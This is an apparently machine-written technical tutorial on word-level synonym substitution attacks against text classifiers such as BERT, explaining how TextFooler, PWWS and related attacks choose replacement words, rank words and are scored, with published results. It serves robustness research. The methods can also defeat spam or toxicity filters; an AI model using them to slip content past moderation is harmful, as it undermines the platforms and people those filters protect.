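# Word-level synonym substitution attacks on text classifiers

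## What a word-substitution attack does and how it is scored

A text classifier is a model that assigns each text one label from a fixed list, and a word-substitution attack replaces a few words of a text with supposed synonyms until that label changes. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) gives a typical example from film reviews. In the sentence "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality," the paper's attack, TextFooler, replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". Most people would read both versions as a complaint, but the classifier labeled one positive and the other negative.

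Someone could use a word-substitution attack to get past a spam or toxicity filter, but researchers mostly use it as a test, on the assumption that the more often it succeeds, the less robust the model is. A success rate can be high because the model depends on particular words in a way that no reader does, or because the attack's rules are so loose that many of the "synonyms" change the meaning. When Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) tightened TextFooler's rules in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, its success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points on all five datasets they tried, so loose rules are a serious possible explanation for any published success rate.

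The idea came from image recognition, where researchers showed in 2013 and 2014 that changes too small for a person to see could make a classifier mislabel a picture. Text is made of discrete words, so a reader can see any swap, and researchers therefore required the altered text to keep its meaning rather than look unchanged. Papernot and colleagues attacked recurrent networks with altered word sequences in 2016, and HotFlip used the model's gradients to choose swaps in 2017. In 2018 Alzantot and colleagues published a genetic attack that draws synonyms from word embeddings (vectors that represent words). PWWS and TextFooler came in 2019. In 2020 BAE and BERT-Attack took their replacement words from the language model BERT, and *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues) gathered 16 published attacks into one software library. Misspelling attacks developed alongside these, but spell-checkers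 often filter them out (*RTD-Guard*, 2026).

### Tasks, datasets and target models

Most published figures come from a handful of English datasets. In sentiment analysis, the classifier decides whether a review is positive or negative, and in topic classification, it assigns a news item to a subject. In textual entailment, it labels a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, as entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the two conflict, and neutral otherwise. The sizes and lengths below are from Jin and colleagues.

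| Dataset | Texts and labels | Training / test texts | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | Single sentences from film reviews; 2 labels | 9,000 / 1,000 | 20 |
| IMDB | Whole film reviews; 2 labels | 25,000 / 25,000 | 215 |
| Yelp | Customer reviews; 2 labels | 560,000 / 38,000 | 152 |
| AG's News | Titles and descriptions of news articles; 4 topics | 120,000 / 7,600 | 43 |
| SNLI | Sentence pairs derived from image captions; 3 labels | 570,000 / 3,000 | 8 |
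| MultiNLI | Sentence pairs from speech, fiction and government reports; 3 labels | 433,000 / 10,000 | 11 |

*Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (Gupta, Blum and colleagues, 2023) gives a length of 33.9 words for MultiNLI because it joins premise and hypothesis. The figure of 11 apparently counts only the hypothesis, which is the part attacks usually alter. Length matters because three replacements change 15% of an average MR sentence but about 1.4% of an average IMDB review, while the longer text offers far more positions to try.

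The target model, or the classifier under attack, is usually one of three kinds. A convolutional network applies filters to short windows of neighbouring words. A recurrent network, typically an LSTM, processes words one after another and keeps a running summary. BERT is a larger network that its developers trained to predict hidden words from their context and that users train further on their own task. The versions that Jin and colleagues attacked had test accuracies on MR of 79.9% (convolutional), 82.2% (recurrent) and 85.8% (BERT). All three are old and small by current standards, but *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) still uses them on MR, which keeps new figures comparable with old ones.

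### The definition, and the four parts of an attack

Write F for the target model, X for a text and Y for its correct label, and suppose that the model starts out right, so that F(X) = Y. In the formulation of Jin and colleagues, an altered text X′ counts as a valid adversarial example if

F(X′) ≠ Y and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε

where Sim is a similarity score between 0 and 1 and ε is a minimum that the attacker sets. *SEP-Attack* (2026) has the same condition turned round, with a distance that must stay below a limit.

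The first half of the condition is easy to check. The second half is a proxy for the requirement that the correct label of X′ is still Y, which no program can check reliably. Even a substitution that perfectly preserves meaning does not always preserve the label. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Meaning and label are much more closely linked in sentiment classification, where the practical problem is that words that are not synonyms can still have similarity scores high enough to pass.

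The *TextAttack* paper splits every attack into four parts, and later surveys such as *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) have adopted the scheme:

- The goal says what counts as fooling the model. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, a targeted attack only a chosen one. With two labels there is no difference.
- The candidate sets hold the replacement words that the attack may try at each position. (The paper's own term is "transformation", which also covers misspellings and deletions.)
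- The constraints are yes-or-no tests that an altered text has to pass, for example that the new word has the same part of speech as the old one.
- The search method decides which of the allowed texts to try, and in which order.

In the film review, the candidate set for "contrived" contained "engineered", and the swap passed the constraints. The search method combined it with two other swaps to meet the goal. Candidate sets and constraints determine the search space, which is the set of all texts the attack is allowed to produce, and the search method chooses which of these texts to try.

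Here are four well-known attacks broken down this way, following the *TextAttack* paper. All four are untargeted, and the library's versions do not replace stop words such as "the".

| Attack | Candidate sets | Main constraints | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues | Neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings | Share of words changed, distance between word vectors, fit with a language model | Genetic algorithm |
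| PWWS | Synonyms from WordNet | None beyond stop words | Greedy, by importance score |
| TextFooler | Neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings | Distance between word vectors, part of speech, sentence-encoder similarity | Greedy, by importance score |
| BAE | Predictions of a masked language model | Part of speech, sentence-encoder similarity | Greedy, by importance score |

Counter-fitted embeddings are word vectors adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart. WordNet is a lexical database that groups words by sense. A masked language model, such as BERT, is trained to predict hidden words. A sentence encoder turns a sentence into a vector, so the angle between two vectors can serve as a similarity score. An importance score measures how much the model's prediction depends on one word. A greedy search tries replacements for the most important words first and keeps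 the best one it finds for each. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of altered texts and recombines the most promising ones.

The table also helps explain why published success rates are hard to compare. TextFooler and the genetic attack draw candidates from the same source but differ in both constraints and search method. Morris and colleagues held the constraints equal and found that TextFooler's higher success rate came from its looser constraints, not a better search method. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) notes more generally that a larger search space amounts to a looser definition of a valid adversarial example, which makes success more likely whatever the model.

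### What the attacker can see

Attacks also differ in how much access to the target model they need. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which indicate how strongly each input word affects the prediction. With score-based access, the attacker sees only the model's confidence in each label, and with label-only access, only the predicted label.

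If a swap lowers the model's confidence in "negative" from 0.97 to 0.71, a score-based attacker sees the drop, keeps the swap and moves on to the next word. A single replacement often does not change the label, so an attacker who sees only the label gets "negative" both times and learns almost nothing. *TextDecepter* (Saxena, 2020) works around this by also submitting single sentences and groups of sentences from the text, where a replacement is more likely to change the label. Saxena argues that label-only access is the realistic case for something like comment moderation, although the language services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft did return scores when he wrote.

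*Learning to Attack* (2020) adds blind attacks, which use no output from the target model. The closest current equivalent is the transfer attack. *SEP-Attack*, for example, prepares its altered texts on substitute models and relies on some of those texts also fooling the target.

A robustness figure is meaningful only if the reader knows what access the attacker had to the model. TextFooler is score-based, meaning it relies on the model's confidence scores, so hiding those scores stops it from running as written but doesn't make the model any less fragile.

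### Why an attack has to search

If a text has W replaceable positions and T candidates for each, every position has T + 1 options, counting the original word. Yoo and colleagues calculate that this allows (T + 1)^W − 1 altered texts. Ten positions with five candidates each allow 6^10 − 1 = 60,466,175. At a thousand queries (calls to the target model) per second, trying them all would take almost 17 hours for one short sentence and nearly two years for the thousand sentences of a typical test. Constraints remove many of these combinations, but longer texts and larger candidate sets add far more.

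Attacks search with shortcuts, so they can miss substitutions that would fool the model. If an attack finds nothing within its query budget (the number of calls allowed per text), a more thorough search of the same space might still succeed. After-attack accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the best possible attacker in that space. Certified accuracy gives a lower limit on the same quantity. It is the share of inputs for which the correct prediction is guaranteed, by proof or with a stated probability, against every allowed substitution.

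Query budgets vary widely between papers. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) allow 50 queries per word of the text in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, or 2,200 for a 44-word news item. Gupta and colleagues set no limit, to make conditions as hard as possible for the defence, and remark that the field has no established protocol.

### The measures and how to convert them

Two measures describe the damage. After-attack accuracy is the share of all tested texts that the model still gets right once every successful alteration has been applied; texts it got wrong from the start count as wrong. Attack success rate is the share of originally correct texts for which the attack finds an allowed text that the model misclassifies. With the clean accuracy (the accuracy before the attack) in hand, each follows from the other:

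success rate = (clean accuracy − after-attack accuracy) / clean accuracy

after-attack accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate)

In the experiment of Jin and colleagues, BERT's accuracy on MR fell from 86.0% to 11.5%. Per thousand sentences, the model classified 860 correctly before the attack, and the attack made it misclassify 745 of those, leaving 115 correct. The success rate is therefore (86.0 − 11.5) / 86.0 = 86.6%, which matches the figure Morris and colleagues report for TextFooler on this dataset. With a sample of a thousand, an after-attack accuracy of 11.5% has a sampling error of about two percentage points either way, so small differences between methods mean little.

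Other measures describe the effort an attack takes and the quality of its output. The perturbation rate is the number of replaced words divided by the length of the text. It is 25% in the opening example (3 of 12 words) and averages 16.7% for BERT on MR. Attackers want a low rate, while a high one is good for defenders because it means that fooling the model took many changes. A sentence encoder usually scores semantic similarity, but it is often the same encoder the attack used as a constraint, so the score is a weak independent check. The score also varies with text length: TextFooler's average against BERT is 0.86 on IMDB and 0.45 on SNLI. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proposes a "real" success rate that counts only examples whose meaning human annotators accept. This rate is closer to the formal definition than any encoder score, but it is expensive to obtain.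 The average number of queries measures how much work the attack needed.

Papers define "success rate" differently. Saxena defines it as the difference between the two accuracies, which would make the BERT result 74.5%. *LimeAttack* (2023) divides the number of misclassified texts by the size of the whole set. If that set still includes sentences the model got wrong before the attack, the same run scores 88.5%. Gupta and colleagues report an "adversarial accuracy" of 100 minus the success rate. If the success rate is counted over originally correct texts, this gives 13.4%, while the after-attack accuracy is 11.5%. Comparing these two numbers directly would make a defence look almost two points better than it is.

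When a paper reports all three figures, recomputing the success rate shows which definition it uses. For their undefended BERT, Li and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 94.5%, an accuracy under attack of 19.1% and a success rate of 79.6%. The formula above gives 79.8%, while dividing by all texts would give 80.9%, so they evidently exclude texts that the model misclassified before the attack.

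*Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) also leaves out texts that the model misclassifies before the attack, so that clean accuracy does not confound the result. That is sensible, but the success rate can then be misleading when a defence makes the model worse on ordinary text. The *TextAttack* paper contains an example. A recurrent network trained on 3,000 texts from SST-2, another film-review dataset, had an accuracy of 77.30% on clean text and 64.57% under the HotFlip attack. After training on TextFooler's adversarial examples, it had 61.85% and 55.75%. HotFlip's success rate fell from 16.5% to 9.9%, yet accuracy under attack also fell, by almost nine points, because the retrained model misclassified many more texts before any attack, and the success rate excludes those texts.

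## Choosing replacement words from thesauri and word embeddings

An attack can only use the words in its candidate sets, so where those words come from partly decides the success rate before any search begins. Three common sources are context-free, meaning that they return the same list for a word whatever sentence it stands in. They are the thesaurus WordNet, nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings, and HowNet, a database that describes each word by its basic units of meaning. (Masked language models propose words to suit the sentence.)

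*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) shows how three attacks changed a line from an IMDB review, "Full of dread from the first moment to its dark ending." The attack using embeddings produced "Total of anxiety", the one using WordNet produced "Broad of dread", and the one using HowNet produced "Ample of dread". Each replacement for "full" is a reasonable synonym in some contexts, such as "total" for a full refund or "broad" for a full skirt, but none works before "of dread", where "full" means "filled". All three attacks also replaced "best" in the previous sentence, and all three changed the classifier's prediction from positive to negative.

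### WordNet synonym sets

WordNet keeps a separate synonym set for each sense of a word. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example of "recommend", whose only synonym is "commend" when it means expressing a good opinion, but which has the synonyms "urge" and "advocate" when it means pushing for something. An attack on "I highly recommend it" should therefore try only "commend", but PWWS tries the synonyms of every sense.

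Chiang and Lee examined the 26,600 words that PWWS replaced in 4,140 successful attacks on a BERT model that sorts AG's News items by topic. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense, while 75.4% were synonyms in a wrong sense and 3.8% were other forms of the same word. For example, PWWS changed "Around the world" to "Around the cosmos", and replaced "blood" with "lineage" in an item about a scientist who had analysed a politician's blood.

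The 75.4% figure probably overstates the damage. A program assigned the word senses, and WordNet divides senses so finely that a synonym from a neighbouring sense sometimes keeps enough of the meaning. For example, "I highly advocate it" is clumsy but still praise. The topic of a news item can also remain clear after a bad substitution. Even so, nobody would write "Around the cosmos Ukrainian presidential candidate", so a classifier's error on it is weak evidence of how the classifier handles ordinary paraphrases.

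WordNet has no synonyms for many words, names in particular, and Zang and colleagues found an average of only 3.1 to 3.6 candidates per word on their three datasets. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019), which introduced PWWS, adds a separate rule for names. The attack may replace a name with another of the same type, such as one place with another, and it picks the most frequent name that never occurs in texts with the correct label. The new name is not a synonym, and the rule favors names that point to a different label. For example, a place name that appears only in sports reports is some evidence that a text is about sport.

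### Nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings

GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. These include opposites, since people write about expensive and inexpensive hotels in much the same sentences. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha et al., 2016) lists "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive" as the five nearest GloVe neighbours of "expensive". An attack that used this list against a sentiment model could reverse the meaning of a review and count the changed prediction as a success.

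Counter-fitting adjusts existing vectors with the help of lists of synonyms and antonyms. It measures the distance between two words as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so words that point the same way have distance 0 and words at right angles have distance 1. With d for the original distance of a pair and d′ for its new distance, the procedure looks for vectors that make this total as small as possible:

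cost = Σ max(0, 1 − d′) over antonym pairs
 + Σ d′ over synonym pairs
 + Σ max(0, d′ − d) over pairs that were close neighbours at the start

If "expensive" and "inexpensive" start with a cosine of 0.8, a distance of 0.2, the pair adds 0.8 to the loss. This contribution falls to zero only when the two vectors are at right angles. Synonyms add to the loss until their vectors coincide. The last sum penalises pairs that were originally within a distance of 0.2 for drifting apart, so when a word moves, its neighbours tend to move with it. Mrkšić and colleagues weighted the three sums equally, and the procedure took less than two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford".

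They tested the result on SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people had ranked by similarity. The rank correlation with the human judgments rose from 0.41 to 0.58 for GloVe and from 0.69 to 0.74 for Paragram-SL999, a set of vectors already trained on paraphrases.

That is a real improvement, but it relies on only 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs for a vocabulary of the 76,427 most frequent words in a collection of film subtitles. With about 0.8 listed synonyms per word, nearly all of the 50 neighbours an attack retrieves are neighbours because of the original vectors, not the lists. If two opposites appear in neither list, the last sum in the formula even helps to keep them close together. *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017), which presents a later method, adds that counter-fitting moves each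 listed pair regardless of how the two words relate to the rest of the vocabulary.

Chiang and Lee examined the 30 nearest neighbours of words that TextFooler had replaced in AG's News. On average, 0.22 of the 30 were WordNet synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 were synonyms in a wrong sense, 1.55 were other forms of the same word, and 27.22 were none of these. The neighbours of "private" include "personal" and "confidential" but also "soldier", "camera" and "fenced", because a single vector represents every sense of the word. Those of "team" include "squad" and "appliances". Foreign words such as "grupo" and "jeux" also appear. In one headline, TextFooler changed "Second Private Team" to "Second Privy Remit".

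No human judged the 27.22 unclassified neighbours, and WordNet's synonym lists are narrow. It has no synonym for "pie", although "tart" would work in many sentences. The count also found no antonyms, but this is weak evidence that opposites are absent, because Chiang and Lee looked up antonyms in WordNet and Mrkšić and colleagues had already used WordNet's antonyms to push words apart. Words that are opposites in a looser sense can still be chosen as replacements. In an example from Zang and colleagues, an embedding-based attack changed "One of the worst films" to "One of the biggest films", and the classifier's switch from negative to positive was arguably correct.

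### HowNet sememes

A sememe is a minimal unit of meaning. HowNet uses about 2,000 sememes to describe over 100,000 English and Chinese words, labeling each sense of a word separately. Zang and colleagues allow one word to replace another if any sense of the first has exactly the same sememes as any sense of the second. They replace only content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs), and the replacement must have the same part of speech as the original. The attack looks up each word's base form and then inflects the replacement to match the original, so a plural stays plural.

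Because HowNet covers all kinds of words, including those for which WordNet has no synonyms, this rule yields far more candidates, an average of 13.9 per word on IMDB, 11.0 on SST-2 and 12.9 on SNLI. For "pie" in "She breaks the pie dish", WordNet has no candidates. The embeddings give "tart", "pizza", "apple", "cake", "cheesecake" and "shoemaker", the last apparently because "cobbler" means both a dessert and a person who mends shoes. HowNet gives 63 words, including "cake", "cheese", "popcorn" and "ham".

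Zang and colleagues see this as a strength, arguing that sememes exclude the related but dissimilar words that embeddings let in. The list for "pie" suggests otherwise, since it includes "ham", which is also a food but not a synonym. Two thousand sememes seem too few to distinguish all such words. The rule also ignores which sense of a word the sentence uses, as "Ample of dread" shows.

The harm done by replacing a word with a related word that isn't a synonym depends on the task. In sentiment classification, changing "pie" to "cake" in a negative film review usually leaves the review negative. In textual entailment, such a change can alter the correct label. Jin and colleagues describe a premise about a running kid with the hypothesis "a kid is running", which follows from it. If an attack changes "kid" to "girl" in the hypothesis, it no longer follows from the premise. The correct label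 becomes neutral, and a model that predicts neutral is right.

### Cheap filters

Attacks usually clean these lists with a few inexpensive checks. None of them needs a query to the target model.

A stop-word filter helps keep the text grammatical, but it can miss words. In one TextFooler output printed by Chiang and Lee, "should not be prescribed" became "planned not be planned", so the stop-word list evidently left out "should". In a PWWS output, "A company" became "amp company", because A is also the symbol for ampere. Every lower-case "a" in the same text was unchanged, which suggests that the filter was case-sensitive.

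A part-of-speech filter would remove "afford" from the neighbours of "expensive", but it would keep "total", "broad" and "ample" as neighbours of "full" because all four are adjectives. Jin and colleagues report a similar failure in TextFooler's output, where "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other". "Testify" matches "show" only in the sense of proving something, but it passed the filter because it is a verb. The filter checks word class but not inflection, so the verb also lost its "-s".

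TextFooler also changed "A man with headphones is biking" to "A man with headphones is motorcycle". The meaning is close enough, but the new sentence is ungrammatical. Jin and colleagues trace the error to "biking", which can be a noun or a verb. Their paper describes a filter that requires the replacement to have the same part of speech, but Chiang and Lee list TextFooler as allowing swaps between nouns and verbs. Under that looser rule, "motorcycle" would be allowed even if TextFooler had correctly tagged "biking" as a verb.

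The remaining two filters, a maximum number of neighbours and a minimum similarity, apply to embeddings. For TextFooler, Jin and colleagues take up to 50 neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, values they chose by trial. Chiang and Lee give TextFooler's minimum as 0.5, which is much looser. A minimum cosine is good at removing unrelated words but poor at removing synonyms for the wrong sense of a word. When Chiang and Lee tried to separate right-sense from wrong-sense synonyms by cosine alone, they scored 0.627, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

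Some attacks limit the distance between vectors instead. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 × cosine, so either limit can be converted into the other. The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues uses 8 neighbours and a limit of 0.5. Zang and colleagues describe that limit as a Euclidean distance, which means the cosine must be at least 0.875. Chiang and Lee describe it as a mean square error. If they mean the squared distance, the cosine must be at least 0.75.

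### What the source contributes to the success rate

To separate the effect of the source from that of the search method, Zang and colleagues combined each of the three sources with a greedy search, a genetic algorithm and a particle swarm (a method that moves a population of altered texts towards the best ones found so far). Their targets were a recurrent network (a BiLSTM) and BERT, with 1,000 correctly classified texts from each dataset. They discarded any result that changed more than 25% of the words. With the greedy search, the attacks succeeded on the following percentages of texts:

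| Source | BiLSTM, IMDB | BiLSTM, SST-2 | BiLSTM, SNLI | BERT, IMDB | BERT, SST-2 | BERT, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 80.9 | 69.0 | 47.7 | 62.5 | 56.2 | 42.4 |
| WordNet | 87.2 | 73.3 | 57.7 | 73.0 | 64.6 | 52.7 |
| HowNet | 95.2 | 87.7 | 70.4 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 66.3 |

With the same model and search method, switching from embeddings to HowNet added 14 to 24 percentage points, and switching from WordNet to HowNet added 8 to 14. With the particle swarm, HowNet's lead over WordNet was about as large on SST-2 and SNLI but only 1 to 3 points on IMDB, where both sources came close to 100%. The greedy figures are the safest for comparing sources because the published results for embeddings with the particle swarm and for HowNet with the genetic algorithm are identical in all six columns, probably because of a copying error.

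Much of HowNet's advantage must come from the length of its lists. For a text with ten replaceable words, the average list lengths for SST-2 allow about 1.3 million altered texts with WordNet and about 60 billion with HowNet. WordNet's lists were about as long as the embedding lists, so length does not explain why WordNet beat the embeddings. The embedding attack took 8 neighbours of each word and kept the 4 that a language model rated most likely in the sentence. The WordNet attack did not filter its candidates this way, so it kept wrong-sense words like "broad", which may affect a classifier more.

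It is harder to tell whether the extra successes are genuine. Zang and colleagues had three people label each of 200 altered SST-2 sentences per attack, but only for three complete attacks, each with its own search method. Against BERT, the altered sentences kept their original label in 72.0% of cases for HowNet with the particle swarm, 66.5% for WordNet with greedy search and 74.5% for embeddings with the genetic algorithm. These differences were not statistically significant, and even unaltered sentences kept theirs in only 90.0% of cases. The sentiment results therefore give no sign that HowNet's longer lists produced more invalid examples. Nobody checked SNLI, where replacing one food with another matters most and where HowNet's lead over the embeddings was largest.

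Zang and colleagues also loosened the embedding attack, allowing 20 neighbours instead of 8, twice the distance, and 10 words after the language-model check instead of 4. Its success rate against BERT on SST-2 rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, but the share of successes that kept their label fell from 74.5% to 56.5%. Multiplying the two gives 49 valid successes per hundred sentences before the change and 47 after, so the 17-point gain came entirely from invalid examples. Against the BiLSTM, the same calculation gives a rise from 44 to 54, so some of that gain came from valid examples.

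### What to record about a source

The name of an attack is not enough to rebuild its search space. The version of PWWS in the TextAttack library leaves out the rule for names, because that rule needs the full dataset and its labels in advance. "Counter-fitted embeddings" is ambiguous too. Chiang and Lee speak of counter-fitted GloVe vectors, while Jin and colleagues say that theirs achieved the best results on SimLex-999, which fits the Paragram version. A usable record covers at least:

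- the exact database release or vector file, and any words the tester excluded, such as those outside the target model's vocabulary;
- the lookup rule, including whether it pools all senses, how it handles inflected forms and what it does with names;
- the maximum number of neighbours, the similarity limit with its unit (cosine, distance or squared distance), and the order of the filters;
- the part-of-speech tagger, any word classes it treats as interchangeable, and the stop-word list with its treatment of capitals;
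- the average number of candidates per word after filtering, which quickly reveals a mismatch between two set-ups.

Lookup in a context-free source depends only on the word, so a tester can publish the unfiltered candidates as a single file with one line per word. Another tester then needs only that file and the filters to reproduce the candidate sets.

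## Ranking words by importance and replacing them greedily

Once every position has a candidate set, an attack must choose which words to replace, in what order and with which candidates. TextFooler and PWWS rank the words by an importance score and replace them one at a time until the label changes. Researchers still use both attacks as standard tests. For example, *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) evaluates a defence with TextFooler, PWWS and TextBugger (which also misspells words), on the grounds that the TextAttack library offers few attacks from after 2021.

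### How TextFooler scores a word

TextFooler deletes one word at a time and queries the target model with what is left. Write F_Y(X) for the model's confidence in the correct label Y, and X∖w for the text without the word w. If the model still answers Y after the deletion, the importance score is the drop in confidence:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

If the deletion changes the label to some other label Z, Jin and colleagues add a second term, the rise in the model's confidence in Z:

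I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)]

In a task with only two labels, the second term never changes the ranking. Because the two confidences add up to 1, the term doubles the score of each word it applies to. It applies only to words whose deletion pushes the confidence in Y below 0.5, and those words already had the largest drops.

When deleting a word changes the predicted label, TextFooler scores the word by adding the rise in the new label's confidence to the fall in the original label's. With three labels, this addition can change the order in which it tries words. For example, a model might give an entailment pair 0.60 for entailment, 0.25 for contradiction and 0.15 for neutral. Deleting one word leaves 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, so the label stays the same and the word scores 0.20. Deleting another leaves 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, which changes the label to contradiction. Confidence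 in entailment falls by only 0.15, but confidence in contradiction rises by 0.25, so this word scores 0.40 and TextFooler tries it first.

The released code replaces each word with a placeholder for unknown words instead of deleting it. A user on the project's GitHub page pointed this out and worried that BERT might split the placeholder into several pieces that disturb the rest of the sentence. The reply was that both versions had been tried and the difference was not obvious. Yoo and colleagues ran both variants in 15 combinations of model, dataset and candidate source, and the success rates never differed by more than 1.6 percentage points. A tester can use either variant, but replicating a result exactly requires knowing which one was used.

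Neither variant accounts for the available synonyms. A word may be essential to the prediction and still have no replacement that noticeably changes the model's output, in which case TextFooler wastes its first round of queries on that word.

### TextFooler's replacement loop

After scoring every word, TextFooler sorts them from the highest score to the lowest and removes the stop words. For each remaining word it then goes through the following steps:

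1. Take the word's filtered candidates from the counter-fitted embeddings.
2. Insert each candidate into the current version of the text, which already contains any earlier replacements, and drop the candidate if the sentence encoder's similarity score is too low.
3. Query the target model with every text that is left.
4. If any of these texts changes the label, return the one that the encoder rates closest to the original, and stop.
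5. Otherwise keep the candidate that leaves the lowest confidence in the correct label, provided that this is lower than before. If no candidate lowers the confidence, leave the word alone. Move on to the next word.

If the ranking runs out before the label changes, the attack has failed on that text.

TextFooler's preference for close synonyms in step 4 applies only to the last word it replaces. For every earlier word, step 5 picks the candidate that most lowers the model's confidence in the original label from those that passed the checks, even if it is a loose synonym. In an output with four replacements, only the last was chosen for its closeness to the original word.

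Jin and colleagues also describe step 2 inconsistently. In their pseudocode, the encoder compares each new text with the current version, but in their explanation it compares the new text with the original. Under the pseudocode's rule, small changes can each pass the test while the final text falls below the minimum similarity to the original. Comparing with the original is safer in a reimplementation because the formal definition of an adversarial example requires it.

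### How PWWS sets the order

Probability weighted word saliency (PWWS), a method from Ren and colleagues, considers each word's synonyms before ranking the words. It needs three quantities for each word.

The saliency S(w) is the drop in confidence when the attack replaces w with a marker for an unknown word. It is the same kind of measurement as TextFooler's first term. (Descriptions of PWWS vary here too: Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, define saliency by removing the word.)

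The best synonym's effect, ΔP(w), is the largest drop in confidence that replacing w with one of its candidates can cause. To find this value for every word, PWWS has to test every candidate of every word in the original text.

The score H(w) combines the two:

H(w) = softmax(S)(w) × ΔP(w), where softmax(S)(w) = e^S(w) / Σ e^S(v)

and the sum runs over all words v in the text. The softmax turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1. PWWS then replaces words with their best synonyms in order of H until the label changes.

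Saliency plays a smaller role in the formula than the name suggests. Two saliencies from the same text can differ by at most 1, because each is the same starting confidence minus some number between 0 and 1. After the softmax, the largest weight is therefore at most e ≈ 2.7 times the smallest. The synonym effects have no such limit, and one can easily be 40 times another. In practice, the order depends mostly on the effect of each word's best synonym, and saliency matters mainly when those effects are close. Yoo and colleagues describe the score as a plain product of the two drops, without a softmax. In that version, a word with zero saliency would score zero no matter how damaging its best synonym was.

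PWWS uses the original text to choose each word's synonym and the order of replacement. It never checks whether a synonym still lowers the classifier's confidence after other words have changed. TextFooler also ranks the words only once, but it tests candidate synonyms in the text as modified so far and skips a word if none of them lowers the confidence.

### An invented example

Suppose a classifier labels a short review containing the words "tedious", "dull" and "film" as negative with a confidence of 0.80, and the only other label is positive. In this example, the numbers are invented, and replacing a word with the unknown-word marker has the same effect as deleting it.

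| Word | Drop when deleted | Drop from best synonym | Softmax weight | PWWS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tedious | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.388 | 0.019 |
| dull | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.334 | 0.133 |
| film | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.279 | 0.003 |

TextFooler starts with "tedious", because deleting it lowers the confidence the most. The best synonym lowers the confidence to 0.75. The label is still negative, but the confidence has fallen, so TextFooler keeps the replacement and goes on to "dull". If that synonym has the same effect as before, the confidence falls to 0.35 and the label changes. PWWS starts with "dull", reaches 0.40 with its first replacement and stops there.

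Both attacks succeed, so their success rates on this review are the same, but TextFooler changed two words where one was enough. To find its better order, PWWS had to test the synonyms of "film", which TextFooler did not test. The extra work is small for three words, but in a long review PWWS tests candidates for hundreds of words that it never replaces.

The softmax in the table covers only three words. Including more words would shrink these three weights by the same factor, so their order would not change.

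### TextFooler's results on BERT

Jin and colleagues attacked BERT with 1,000 texts from each dataset. The table includes Fake News, a set of long articles labelled real or fake, and both MultiNLI development sets. Pairs in the "matched" set come from the same genres as the training data, and pairs in the "mismatched" set come from other genres. The number of replaced words is approximate because it is the perturbation rate multiplied by the average length.

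| Dataset | Clean accuracy (%) | After-attack accuracy (%) | Perturbation rate (%) | Words replaced | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0 | 11.5 | 16.7 | 3 | 166 |
| IMDB | 90.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 | 13 | 1,134 |
| Yelp | 97.0 | 6.6 | 13.9 | 21 | 827 |
| AG's News | 94.2 | 12.5 | 22.0 | 9 | 357 |
| Fake News | 97.8 | 19.3 | 11.7 | 104 | 4,403 |
| SNLI | 89.4 | 4.0 | 18.5 | 1–2 | 60 |
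| MultiNLI, matched | 85.1 | 9.6 | 15.2 | 2 | 78 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 82.1 | 8.3 | 14.6 | 2 | 86 |

Entailment was the easiest target. Replacing one or two words, using about 60 queries, was enough to reduce SNLI accuracy to 4.0%. Fake News was the hardest target. TextFooler could readily make the model classify real articles as fake, but making it classify fake articles as real was much harder.

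BERT was also harder to fool than the older networks. On IMDB, the convolutional network's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 0.0% with only 3.5% of the words replaced, and the recurrent network's accuracy fell to 0.3%.

Ranking takes one query per word, or about 20 of the 166 queries on MR and 215 of the 1,134 on IMDB. Nearly all the other queries test candidate replacements.

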